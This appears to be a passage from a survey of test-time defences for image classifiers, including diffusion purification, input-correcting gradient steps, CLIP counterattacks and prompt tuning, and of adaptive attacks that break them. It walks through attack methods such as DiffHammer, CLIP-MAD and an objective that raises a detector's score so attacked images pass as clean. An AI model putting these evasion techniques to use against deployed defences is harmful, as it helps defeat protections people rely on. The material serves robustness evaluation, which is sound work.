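where Jₖ is the derivative of one denoising step. The attacker can compute this exactly, with checkpointing to save memory. And since the noise is not fixed in practice, the attacker needs a perturbation that works for many draws.

Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD with BPDA and EOT. Croce and colleagues measured 33.7% on 1,000 images by running ten steps of APGD with the direct gradient through the purification process, averaging the gradient over 200 draws at each step. The purifier seems to help, since the classifier alone scores 0% under attack, but 33.7% is less than Mądry and colleagues' network achieved in 2017.

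### DiffPure under stronger attacks

DiffPure's designers tried to differentiate through their defence, and measured 70.64% robust accuracy using the flawed adjoint method. Other researchers had relied on BPDA. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim noted that earlier work treated BPDA as the strongest attack on these purifiers, and asked whether attacks using full gradients would be stronger.

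*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists DiffPure at 81.40% under BPDA with EOT but 51.25% under PGD with EOT, although the two tests used slightly different settings. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. Its maps of how purifiers respond to small changes show that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity even on clean images, while diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes. The maps also suggest that purification more often smooths or redirects the perturbation than restores the original image.

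*ADBM* attacked DiffPure, run with 100 denoising steps, using gradient checkpointing, many PGD iterations and many EOT samples. It measured 45.83%, almost the same as Du and colleagues' 45.69%.

Averaging gradients over draws can itself weaken an attack. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that different runs of a purifier may have different weaknesses. Suppose a perturbation is a single number r, where +1 fools 60% of the draws and −1 fools the other 40%. If the loss for each group falls with the squared distance from its best value, an attacker who maximises the average loss will choose r = 0.2, which may fool neither group. An attacker who ignored the smaller group would choose +1 and succeed 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma and prove that it arises when the best perturbations for two groups are far enough apart.

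Their attack, also called DiffHammer, tries to find the largest group of draws that one perturbation can fool. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Purify the current image ten times and record the classifier's loss and gradient for each result.
2. Estimate which draws a single shared perturbation could fool, and give those draws more weight.
3. Average the classifier's gradients with these weights and send the average back through one representative run of the purifier.
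4. Use the result to update the perturbation with a standard attack.

Step 3 saves about nine tenths of the time, because only one run needs a slow backward pass. DiffPure's accuracy fell by only another 3.5 points when Wang and colleagues computed the backward pass for every draw, but it rose by 27.4 points when they left out the purifier's derivative.

They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and purified each adversarial image ten times. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten runs and the share of images classified correctly in all ten. It includes likelihood maximisation, a purifier discussed in the next part.

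| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, all ten right | Likelihood maximisation, average | Likelihood maximisation, all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 87.77% | 74.61% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% | 55.27% | 27.54% |
| PGD with EOT, full gradient | 52.73% | 31.05% | 17.99% | 9.38% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 16.15% | 8.01% |

The averages are the right figures to compare with a static model's robust accuracy. The stricter measure applies when an attacker can submit an image ten times and needs only one success. It also counts errors the attack didn't cause, since the defended classifier gets nearly a quarter of clean images wrong at least once in ten runs. For 46.3% of the images, the attack on DiffPure worked on some draws and failed on others, so a test with one draw per image is a poor measure of the risk from repeated attempts.

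In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that a gradient attack on diffusion purification acts mainly on the diffusion model, steering the denoising until the outputs follow an adversarial distribution. This contradicts the defence's supporters, who assume that the diffusion model brings any input back to the natural images, so that an attacker can only hope to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Kassis and colleagues attribute the earlier results to inaccurate gradients and tests with a single draw, and report that diffusion purification collapses once both are corrected.

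They also introduced an attack that changes the low frequencies of an image. It has no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, and instead limits the change using a neural network's measure of similarity between the original and altered images. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images, repeating the test three times, the accuracy of a version of DiffPure fell to 0%. This shows that the noise fails to drown out broad, smooth changes, but not how DiffPure would do at 8/255, because the attacker may change some pixels by more than that.

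Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested an attacker who knows the exact noise, and concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly rely on randomness to evade the effective attack directions and can do little to remove a perturbation. Lucas and colleagues' test with fixed noise suggested that randomness matters less, but their attack was probably too weak to settle the question.

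### Optimising the image against a diffusion prior

A diffusion model can also supply the term log p(u) in an ordinary optimisation. The defender starts from the received image and takes gradient steps that make the image easier to denoise, because a denoiser makes smaller errors on images like those it was trained on. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this method and calls it likelihood maximisation.

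They pair it with a diffusion classifier, which revives the principle of analysis by synthesis with a single model. The model's denoiser takes a class y as an extra input. For each class, the classifier adds noise to the image at many levels and measures the average denoising error

E ‖D(x + σξ, σ, y) − x‖²,

with a weight for each noise level. The class with the smallest error wins, because a low error corresponds to a high estimate of p(x | y). An attacker does not have to unroll this classifier. Each error comes from one pass through the denoiser, so the attacker can differentiate it directly, although averaging over noise levels and classes takes many passes.

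The figures in the table above are for likelihood maximisation followed by an ordinary classifier, so they do not test the diffusion classifier. Full-gradient PGD reduced the purifier's accuracy to 17.99%, compared with 55.27% under BPDA, and DiffHammer lowered it by less than two further points. The gradient dilemma therefore seems to protect this purifier very little. However, Wesego and Rooshenas list Chen and colleagues' method at 71.68% in a 2026 comparison with the same classifier architecture and budget. Attacks of equal strength are very unlikely to have produced both figures.

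It is easy to run a weak attack on such a defence by accident. If the purifier takes steps

uᵢ₊₁ = uᵢ − η ∇R(uᵢ), with u₀ = x,

then the derivative of each step is I − ηH, where H contains the second derivatives of the objective R. PyTorch, the most widely used deep-learning library, does not keep the information needed for H unless the programmer asks for it. Without it, the software treats ∇R(uᵢ) as a constant and the derivative of every step becomes I. The attacker believes that the gradient goes through the whole optimisation, but is in fact using BPDA with the identity. EOT does not help, because every draw has the same fault.

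Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a defence that purifies images using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One version of CLIPure optimises a similarity score and the other a diffusion objective. Their reported accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0% when the missing derivatives were restored.

The same two researchers have designed purifiers of this type. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, add a model of the attack to the model of natural images. Their method, AAOpt, minimises

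−log p(u) − λ log q(x − u),

where q estimates how likely the difference between the received image and the estimate is to be an adversarial perturbation. This takes the place of the distance d, which treats the perturbation as generic noise. The defender has to train q on adversarial examples, so the defence may work less well against perturbations unlike those in the training set.

TARO, their 2026 method, needs no such model. It denoises the current image at two or three noise levels. The result at high noise, u_c, keeps the broad structure and suppresses more of the perturbation, while the result at low noise, u_f, keeps the detail that the classifier needs. With two levels the defence moves the image towards

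u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

The best ℓ∞ results came at γ = 1.5, which goes beyond u_f and exaggerates the fine detail. A combined version, TARO-AA, also uses AAOpt's model of the perturbation.

Wesego and Rooshenas tested these defences against several attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The main test used PGD with 20 iterations and 20 EOT samples, but with a one-step approximation to the gradient instead of backpropagating through the full optimisation. A smaller test, on 128 images, used AutoAttack with EOT and backpropagated through every step. Score-Opt-O in the table is an earlier method that optimises the image with a single noise level at each step.

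| Purifier | BPDA | PGD, one-step gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 81.36% | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 91.36% | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.90% | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-AA, two noise levels | 92.49% | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO lost 17 points when the attack followed the full optimisation. Its ℓ2 results had already given reason to doubt it. In the main test it scored 88.27% at the ℓ∞ budget but only 69.21% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, whereas DiffPure scored much higher against the ℓ2 attack (82.11%) than against the ℓ∞ attack (51.25%). Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are smoother and more spread out, and so harder for TARO to correct. But an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 that is spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by only about 2.3/255. Such perturbations fit easily within the ℓ∞ budget, so the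 ℓ∞ attack had probably missed many of them. Adding a term that makes the denoised images agree raised TARO's ℓ2 accuracy to 88.99%, but this test also used the one-step gradient.

AAOpt and TARO-AA kept their accuracy under the full-gradient attack, which is better evidence than there is for any other purifier in this part. The attack may still have been weak, because Score-Opt-O's accuracy was nine points higher under it than under PGD, and a stronger attack should have lowered it. Part of that gap may be chance, since the standard error with 128 images is about four points, and other settings may also have differed. AutoAttack's version for randomised models was also weaker than the standard version in some earlier tests.

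AAOpt's accuracy was 85.41% under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure's to 0%, so its model of perturbations seems to cover more than ℓ∞ noise, at least on those 64 images. Useful further tests would be DiffHammer, full-gradient PGD with more iterations, and larger perturbation budgets to check that accuracy eventually reaches zero. All published figures for AAOpt and TARO come from their designers, and no independent re-evaluation is known.

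### Diffusion purification and static models

The best static model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the more careful tests, DiffPure has between about 42% and 46%, and likelihood maximisation with an ordinary classifier has 16%. DiffPure does better at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with 74.49% against DiffHammer, but Wesego and Rooshenas list an adversarially trained network at 85.05% for the same budget. DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 91% is higher than that of many adversarially trained networks but lower than the leading static model's 93.68%.

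Putting a diffusion purifier in front of a robust classifier has not helped much either. Wang and colleagues tried three purifiers with two adversarially trained networks. One network had 60.0% robust accuracy alone and 51.75% with DiffPure under the most effective attack. The other fell from 53.1% to 49.27%. This is probably because the networks learned to classify adversarially perturbed photographs, and the purifier alters images slightly in a different way. The purifier's randomness probably also hurts, because an attacker can exploit it by trying again.

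Later work has tested diffusion purifiers on more than small photographs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests them on full-size images of web pages that AI agents use to make decisions. Its adaptive attack differentiates exactly through every denoising step and averages over noise. Extending this attack to as many as 180 iterations and adding a restart with APGD still lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points on 20 shopping pages, but another's by only 2.5.

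The same paper raised the budget to 128/255 to check for masked gradients, and the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35% on ten pages. An attacker with that budget can turn every page the same uniform grey, so any accuracy above guessing means that the attack missed perturbations that would have worked, even though it used exact gradients.

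## Correcting the input by gradient steps before classification

Diffusion purifiers depend on a large model of natural images. Another group of purifiers takes its guidance from the classifier itself, or from a small helper network attached to it, and changes the pixels in a few gradient steps before the classifier answers. The defender chooses a helper loss A that needs no class label, and looks for

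minimise A(x + d) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε_d,

usually with PGD. The classifier then receives x + d. This is the attacker's own procedure with a different loss, and the defender often uses the same budget.

If the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, the defender can get back to the clean image. A defender who knew the correct class could move the image until the classifier predicted that class. In practice the defender doesn't know it and has to lower A instead. The defence works only if lowering A tends to lead back to the correct class, including on images that an attacker has chosen with A in mind.

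Croce and colleagues tested six defences of this kind on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255: the Hedge Defense, SOAP, AID-Purifier, the anti-adversary defence, and methods by Mao and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues. The table compares the robust accuracy the designers claimed with the accuracy Croce and colleagues measured and the accuracy of the same classifier without the defence.

| Defence | What the gradient steps do | Claimed | Measured | Classifier alone |
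|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | Raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| SOAP | Make the predictions for two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | Lower a contrastive loss | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| AID-Purifier | Make the image look clean to a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Qian and colleagues | Make the image look clean to a detector | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
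| Anti-adversary | Raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

### Losses that stand in for the correct class

The Hedge Defense raises the classification loss summed over all K classes:

maximise Σₖ L(f(x + d), k) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The defence starts from a random point and takes 20 PGD steps of 4/255. Wu and colleagues expected these steps to overturn wrong predictions but not correct ones.

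The formula itself does not favour the correct class. With two classes, of probabilities p and 1 − p, the sum is −log p − log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5, so small steps uphill always raise the probability of the class already predicted. The label can change only because of the random start, or because a step is large enough to cross the boundary. With ten classes, the sum can also rise in other ways, such as by making an unlikely class even less likely, and the leading class may change as a side effect. Whether it changes to the correct class depends on the classifier's gradients, which the attacker can influence.

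Wu and colleagues mostly tested the defence on perturbations computed against the classifier alone, and found gains of 2 to 4 points. They also tried an attack equivalent to BPDA, but it did not account for the random start. Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of the defence, because no official code was available, and combined it with three robust classifiers that scored 63.0%, 59.2% and 45.0% without it. On perturbations computed against the classifier alone, the defence appeared to raise these scores to 65.9%, 65.5% and 54.1%. When an image also had to survive an attack on a shortened version of the defence, the scores were 61.0%, 59.2% and 45.2%, which left almost no gain for any of the classifiers.

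SOAP, by Shi, Holtz and Mishne, relies on self-supervision, meaning a training task that needs no labels. In its best version on CIFAR-10, the helper loss compares the classifier's outputs for two altered copies of the image, a₁(x) and a₂(x):

A(x) = ‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂.

The defender trains the classifier on both this loss and the class labels, hoping that the two tasks will depend on the same robust features. At test time, the defence runs five PGD steps for each of eleven values of ε_d and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

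Agreement between two copies of an image is weak evidence of a correct answer, because the classifier can give both the same wrong label. SOAP's claimed robust accuracy of 51.02% was measured against FGSM perturbations computed on the classifier alone. In the original tests, FGSM often did more damage than PGD, a sign of obfuscated gradients. When Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of APGD with BPDA, averaging gradients over the intermediate images, robust accuracy fell to 3.7%. The classifier has no robustness of its own, so nearly all of SOAP's apparent gain came from the choice of attack.

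*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) uses a contrastive loss. A small network converts the classifier's internal activations for each image into a list of features. The loss is low when altered copies of the same image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. The defence adjusts the input in 40 gradient steps to lower this loss, using two or four random alterations of the input and a set of other images for comparison.

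Their figure of 63.83% was the lowest of three transferred attacks. AutoAttack gave a higher 67.79% because most of the images it passed on were clean. Croce and colleagues obtained 63.9% by transferring APGD perturbations, which made the defence seem 4.5 points better than the classifier alone. When they attacked the defence itself, with BPDA and 16 EOT samples, accuracy fell to 58.4%. It fell to 56.4% when they fixed the random seed and dropped EOT, so what little the defence achieved was partly due to its randomness.

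The released code takes its comparison images from the batch that the attacker supplies, so Croce and colleagues let the attacker alter every image in a batch. They also reduced the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit the computation on one graphics card, which may have weakened the defence. In another version, they kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. This should have helped the defender, but the defence then did not improve on the classifier, even under transferred attacks. The original gain seems to have depended on comparing attacked images with one another.

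AID-Purifier, by Hwang, Lee and Rhee, trains a detector to tell attacked images from clean ones using the classifier's activations. At test time, it adjusts the image in ten gradient steps to lower the detector's estimate that the image has been attacked. Its weakness is that the detector is also a neural network, and can classify an image as clean even when the classifier mislabels it. Hwang and colleagues tested an attack on both networks at once, but it was no stronger than an attack on the classifier alone.

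Croce and colleagues measured the following accuracies. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Test | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CIFAR-100 at 8/255 | SVHN at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With the defence, transferred attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With the defence, direct attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

The defence still helped under direct attack only on SVHN. A longer attack, with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts, lowered robust accuracy there from 29.1% to 25.0%. The SVHN classifier was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% robust accuracy on the dataset from ordinary adversarial training with no purifier.

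The method of Qian and colleagues takes only one step against a similar detector. Its accuracy fell from the claimed 65.07% to 12.6% under APGD on the whole defence, compared with 7.7% for the classifier alone.

### The anti-adversary defence

The clearest case of obfuscation is the anti-adversary defence, which Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues introduced in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2022). The defence takes the class ŷ that the classifier already predicts and moves the image so that the classifier becomes surer of it:

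minimise L(f(x + d), ŷ) over d, with two gradient steps.

An attacker lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and the defence is meant to counter this by raising confidence again. But if the attack has already caused an error, the predicted class ŷ is wrong, and the defence raises confidence in that wrong class. If the prediction is still correct, it was correct without the defence. The defence therefore leaves the decision boundary unchanged, except in rare cases that Croce and colleagues attribute to numerical inaccuracy and that disappear with smaller steps.

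The defence does change the attacker's gradient. In a two-class problem where the correct score leads by m, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.12 for a lead of 2. If the defence increases the lead to 20, the factor falls to about 0.000000002, leaving PGD almost no gradient to follow. The attacker still needs to overcome only the original lead of 2. Attacks that use confidence scores, such as Square Attack, have the same difficulty.

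RayS, which does not use the scores, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence, compared with the claimed 79.2%. APGD perturbations computed on the bare classifier reduced it slightly further, to 63.7% in both cases. Alfarra and colleagues had already noted that such transferred perturbations get round the defence. They had also tried decision-based attacks and measured 86.0% with and without the defence. This was so close to the clean accuracy of 88.0% that the attacks had probably been used wrongly or stopped too soon, but the identical figures already suggested that the defence added no robustness against them.

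### The nine defences together

The study by Croce and colleagues also covered the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues and two defences that adapt the classifier. None of the nine defences in the study significantly improved on static ones.

Five of the nine defences started from a robust classifier. The anti-adversary defence left its accuracy unchanged, and the other four lowered it by between 1 and 5.5 points. Croce and colleagues usually tested 1,000 images, so the smallest of these losses could be chance, and it is safer to conclude that the five defences didn't help than that they all did harm. The remaining four started from a classifier with 7.7% robust accuracy or less. Yoon and colleagues' purifier raised this by 33.7 points, though not to a competitive level, and the other three raised it by between about 4 and 6 points. For four of the nine defences, the measured accuracy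 was less than half what their designers had claimed.

Croce and colleagues still expect that test-time optimisation could bring significant gains. They suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if each added calculation by the defender forced an even larger one on the attacker. None of the nine defences showed such an advantage, and an attacker could defeat the anti-adversary defence with perturbations computed without running it.

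### Moving the image towards every class

A defence that only polishes the classifier's current answer cannot correct it. Blau, Ganz and colleagues avoid this by moving the image towards every class in turn and comparing how far it has to go. They introduced the method as TETRA in 2023, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, and published a revised version called CODIP in 2025, in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*. It works as follows:

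1. For each class i, start from the received image with no change, d = 0.
2. Take gradient steps of fixed length that lower L(f(x + d), i) + (γ/2)‖d‖². The first term makes the image look more like class i to the classifier, and the second keeps it close to the received one.
3. Record the ℓ2 length of the final change.
4. Answer with the class that needed the shortest change.

CODIP uses 30 steps per class, and its distance term has no factor of one half. The method needs an adversarially trained classifier, because the loss gradients of such networks tend to have recognisable structure. Following them towards "cat" adds features of a cat, whereas the same steps with an ordinary network would mostly add noise. An attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so Blau and colleagues expect that it takes less change to turn it into a proper cat than into a horse.

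With two classes, a linear classifier and an optimisation that reaches its minimum, this rule always gives the same answer as the classifier. The pull towards a class is weaker when the classifier already scores it higher, so the higher-scoring class always needs the shorter change. Any correction has to come from the nonlinear scores of a real network or from competition among more than two classes.

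The reported gains reach 23 points on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 26 on ImageNet. The largest gains on CIFAR-10 are against attacks not used in training. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, CODIP raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for ℓ2 perturbations from 29.04% to 51.66%. At the budget the network was trained for, accuracy rose from 69.24% to 78.66%. A much stronger classifier, trained for ℓ∞ perturbations, went from 65.88% to 72.02% at 8/255, while its clean accuracy fell from 91.09% to 88.18%. On CIFAR-100, a network of the same design lost more than nine points of clean accuracy.

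Blau and colleagues obtained these figures by running AutoAttack against the classifier alone because, they say, attacking such defences directly is computationally impossible. Their test therefore has the same fault as several that Croce and colleagues corrected. It is especially lenient here because AutoAttack's successful images tend to lie just past the decision boundary and need only a small change to return to the correct class, which is the easiest case for a rule based on distance. A gain of six points on a strong classifier is about the size of the gains that disappeared under better attacks.

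A direct attack would be computationally demanding but feasible. The changes for different classes do not depend on one another, so the attacker can differentiate through only two of them, lengthening the path to the correct class and shortening the path to one other class. Together these take 60 steps, and gradient checkpointing is practical for much longer runs. The attacker cannot use BPDA with the identity on the complete defence, because the defence returns distances rather than an image. A decision-based attack would still work, but each query would take 300 gradient steps on CIFAR-10.

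The computation required grows with the number of classes, so both versions have a shortcut that considers only the classifier's k most likely classes. With 1,000 classes and k = 10, this makes the defence about 100 times faster, but the defence cannot give the right answer if the correct class is not among those k. Blau and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this weakness, called ranking projected gradient descent (PGD). It replaces the usual PGD loss with a differentiable measure of rank and pushes the correct class out of the top k.

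### Counterattacks on CLIP

Since 2024, much of the work on correcting inputs at test time has moved to CLIP, a model with one network that turns images into lists of features and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the phrase whose features are most similar to the image's. It can therefore sort images into classes it was not trained for.

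An attacker can defeat CLIP with very small perturbations. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tested CLIP on 16 datasets and found that ten steps of PGD at 1/255 reduced its average accuracy from 61.51% to 2.70%. Adversarial training makes CLIP more robust but weakens the broad ability that makes it useful. The most robust of the retrained models they compared had 28.76% accuracy under attack and only 42.30% on clean images.

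Their alternative is Test-time Counterattacks (TTC), which leaves the model unchanged. If g(x) denotes the features of the received image, the defence looks for

maximise ‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖ over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

The method pushes the image as far as possible from its current position in feature space. Xing and colleagues reason that an attacker has trapped the image in a bad region, and that CLIP's image network is expressive enough to move it out. The loss rewards only distance from the starting point, not movement towards the correct class, so it would be unsuitable for a clean image.

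The defence therefore begins with a test. It adds random noise n and measures how far the features drift, relative to their length:

τ = ‖g(x + n) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖.

Xing and colleagues found that attacked images drift unusually little when a small amount of noise is added, which they call "false stability". The defence measures this drift as τ. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and returns it with the random noise still added. If τ is lower, it takes two PGD steps, or five against stronger attacks, and combines the perturbations from all the steps with weights that grow exponentially. With two steps, the last one gets about 87% of the weight.

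The table gives average accuracies over the 16 datasets. Xing and colleagues adapted the Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary defence to CLIP for comparison.

| Defence | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70% | 0.09% | 61.51% |
| Random noise only | 3.86% | 0.06% | 61.61% |
| Anti-adversary | 12.01% | 0.53% | 57.35% |
| Hedge Defense | 13.81% | 1.19% | 56.62% |
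| Averaging over flips and crops | 33.28% | 7.79% | 61.79% |
| TTC, two steps | 39.17% | – | 59.75% |
| TTC, five steps | – | 20.63% | 55.99% |

The anti-adversary defence raised accuracy by nine points under attack and lowered it by four on clean images, although it should not change any labels. The adapted version increases the image's similarity to the favoured phrase without limiting its similarity to the others, so another class can probably end up with a higher score. Averaging CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped views came within six points of TTC at 1/255 and did not reduce clean accuracy, although its results varied a good deal between runs.

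Part of TTC's average gain comes from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, where CLIP does barely better than guessing even on clean images. Its accuracy there is 52.02%, which the attack reduces to 0.08% and TTC restores to 52.85%. This gain of almost 53 points adds about three points to the overall average but has little to do with recognising images.

The comparison with retrained models is also uneven, because the attacker in these tests knows the model's weights but not what the defender does at test time. That is complete knowledge of a retrained model with no test-time defence, but the same attack on TTC is only grey-box, so 39.17% and 28.76% are not directly comparable. Adding TTC to the retrained models gave much smaller gains of about 2 to 2.5 points in two of three cases. Xing and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training making the image network less expressive.

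An attacker who does not know about the defence can still use a stronger attack than ten steps of PGD. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that TTC gives only limited robustness when PGD runs for 100 steps. It proposes counterattacks guided by several views of the image, with a weighting that depends on how corrupted the image seems. TTC's own results also show that stronger attacks need more counterattack steps, but too many steps damage images that were attacked only lightly. Because the defender does not know the attack budget in advance, Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps.

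### Tuning the prompt for each image

With CLIP, a defender can also adjust the text that the model compares with the image, rather than the pixels. Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT) does this by taking gradient steps on the numerical representation of the phrase that surrounds each class name, starting afresh for every image. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) built R-TPT on an earlier method for unusual but unattacked images. Both methods make randomly altered copies of the image, keep those on which CLIP is most certain, and tune the phrase to make the predictions more decisive.

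The earlier method minimises the entropy of the average prediction p̄, a measure of how undecided that average is. Sheng and colleagues split this quantity into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_b) + average of KL(p_b ‖ p̄),

where p_b is the prediction for copy b. The first part is low when each prediction is decisive. The second, a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, is low when the predictions agree.

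Making the predictions agree can be harmful when the image has been attacked. Suppose CLIP gives the attacked original a 98% probability of being a horse, but gives an altered copy, in which cropping has disturbed the perturbation, a 70% probability of being a cat. The average prediction is 64% horse, and the second term pulls the copy towards that average. R-TPT drops this term and lowers only the entropy of each prediction. The original has little entropy left to lower, so the copy has more influence on the tuning, and its prediction can move further towards cat.

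The final answer is a weighted average over all the views. A view gets more weight if its features are similar to those of its nearest neighbours among the other views. An attacked original usually has different features from its altered copies, and in Sheng and colleagues' ImageNet example its weight was close to zero.

On eight datasets, R-TPT averaged 53.7% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD, against 53.2% and 2.4% for CLIP alone. Most of the gain under attack came from the altered copies of each image. A plain ensemble of these copies, with no tuning, scored 41.3% under attack, while the original prompt-tuning method scored 3.6%. The results for one dataset, photographs of aircraft, cannot be right as they stand, because every method's accuracy is the same with and without an attack, even CLIP's. Without that dataset, R-TPT's average under attack would be 49.9% and CLIP's 0.5%.

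Sheng and colleagues computed the perturbations on CLIP before any tuning, arguing that real attackers work from public models and do not know the victim's algorithm. An attacker who did know it could use EOT to find a perturbation that survives random cropping and flipping. If the perturbation also fooled CLIP on the cropped and flipped copies, the attacked original would no longer stand out from them and would regain its influence in the weighting.

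*TAPT* (2024) tuned prompts at test time before *R-TPT* and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, although each of the later papers describes its method as the first test-time defence for CLIP. TAPT can start from prompts adversarially tuned on ImageNet, and reports improvements of 36.6% and 38.0% against AutoAttack with two versions of CLIP.

### Deciding whether an image looks attacked

Like TTC, many defences for CLIP take a measurement of each image and use it to decide whether to correct that image. This protects clean accuracy, since a correction strong enough to undo an attack can easily spoil an ordinary image, but the decision is not always reliable. On clean CIFAR-10 images, TTC had the same accuracy as random noise alone, 81.18%, so it apparently left nearly all of them uncorrected. On clean ImageNet images, accuracy was 59.34% with random noise and 49.39% with TTC, so TTC must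 have treated many ordinary photographs as attacked.

Several papers from 2026 try to find a better measurement. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) keeps the existing defences and changes only when they are used, based on how far the features drift under strong noise. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares the drift under weak and strong noise and uses the relative increase to set the strength of the correction for each image, because defences with a fixed strength lose accuracy sharply as attacks get stronger. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use their observation that the features of attacked images become severely inconsistent as a filter gradually removes frequencies. *TTP*, which pads the image at test time, also detects attacks first and adapts afterwards, and argues that earlier defences cannot reliably tell clean and attacked images apart.

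All these measurements describe images produced by a particular attack. Wu and colleagues, working on the Hedge Defense, had found that attacked images were more sensitive to small amounts of noise than clean ones, while Xing and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP under PGD. Both findings may be correct for the models and attacks tested, but if so, sensitivity to noise cannot identify adversarial examples in general. An attacker who knows which difference the defender expects can look for adversarial examples that lack it.

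TTC shows how simple this could be. The attacker adds the measurement to the usual objective:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · τ(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here λ sets how much weight the attack gives to raising τ so that the image appears clean. Each estimate of τ needs only one more pass through the image network, and the attacker never has to differentiate through the counterattack. If τ reaches 0.2, the defence stops and returns the image with random noise. With random noise alone, CLIP kept 3.86% accuracy at 1/255 and 0.06% at 4/255. It is not known how often a perturbation within the budget can both fool CLIP and raise τ.

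*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (2026), presented at ICML, attacked six recent CLIP defences of this general kind. It found that all six fail under basic adaptive attacks and that their reported robustness was substantially overestimated. It attributes the failure to a shared assumption that some measurement can separate clean images from attacked ones and determine whether the defence should keep or change CLIP's prediction.

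The paper then introduces an attack on that assumption, CLIP-MAD ("Manipulating Assumed Difference"), which produces a wider range of adversarial images than the measurement was built to recognise. It avoids the heavy computation of a gradient through the complete defence, and attackers can add it to existing methods to make them stronger. In tests on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various test-time defences. The designers of the six defences are not known to have replied. Basic adaptive attacks had already succeeded, so a more accurate detector would probably not be enough to repair these defences. The correction that follows detection would also have to withstand an attacker who expects it.

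Some designers had acknowledged the danger. Xing and colleagues list adaptive attacks among TTC's limitations and discuss possible ones in an appendix. *Beyond False Stability* argues that the weaker test is realistic because an attacker can download CLIP but will not know what a particular service does with an image. That may be true of a casual attacker, but a determined one can try the published defences one by one, since several come with public code, or query the service with a decision-based attack, which needs no knowledge of the defence.

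## Adapting the classifier to each input or batch

The defences in this section leave the image unchanged and adjust the image classifier before it makes a prediction. Prompt tuning for CLIP instead adjusts the text that the model compares with the image. An attacker with the code can simulate the whole defence if its result depends only on the attacker's own image. This is harder if the defence adapts to a batch of images or retains information from earlier queries, because other people's images then affect the result too.

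### Raising the classifier's confidence

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, introduced defensive entropy minimisation, or dent. If the classifier gives class k the probability p_k, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σₖ p_k log p_k,

which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The defence lowers the entropy by gradient descent on a small part of the network, the batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the activations using their mean and variance, then apply a learned scale and shift. dent can re-estimate the mean and variance from the test images, and it takes gradient steps on the scale and shift. An optional extra step blurs the image by an amount that the defence optimises at the same time. All these changes are undone before the next batch.

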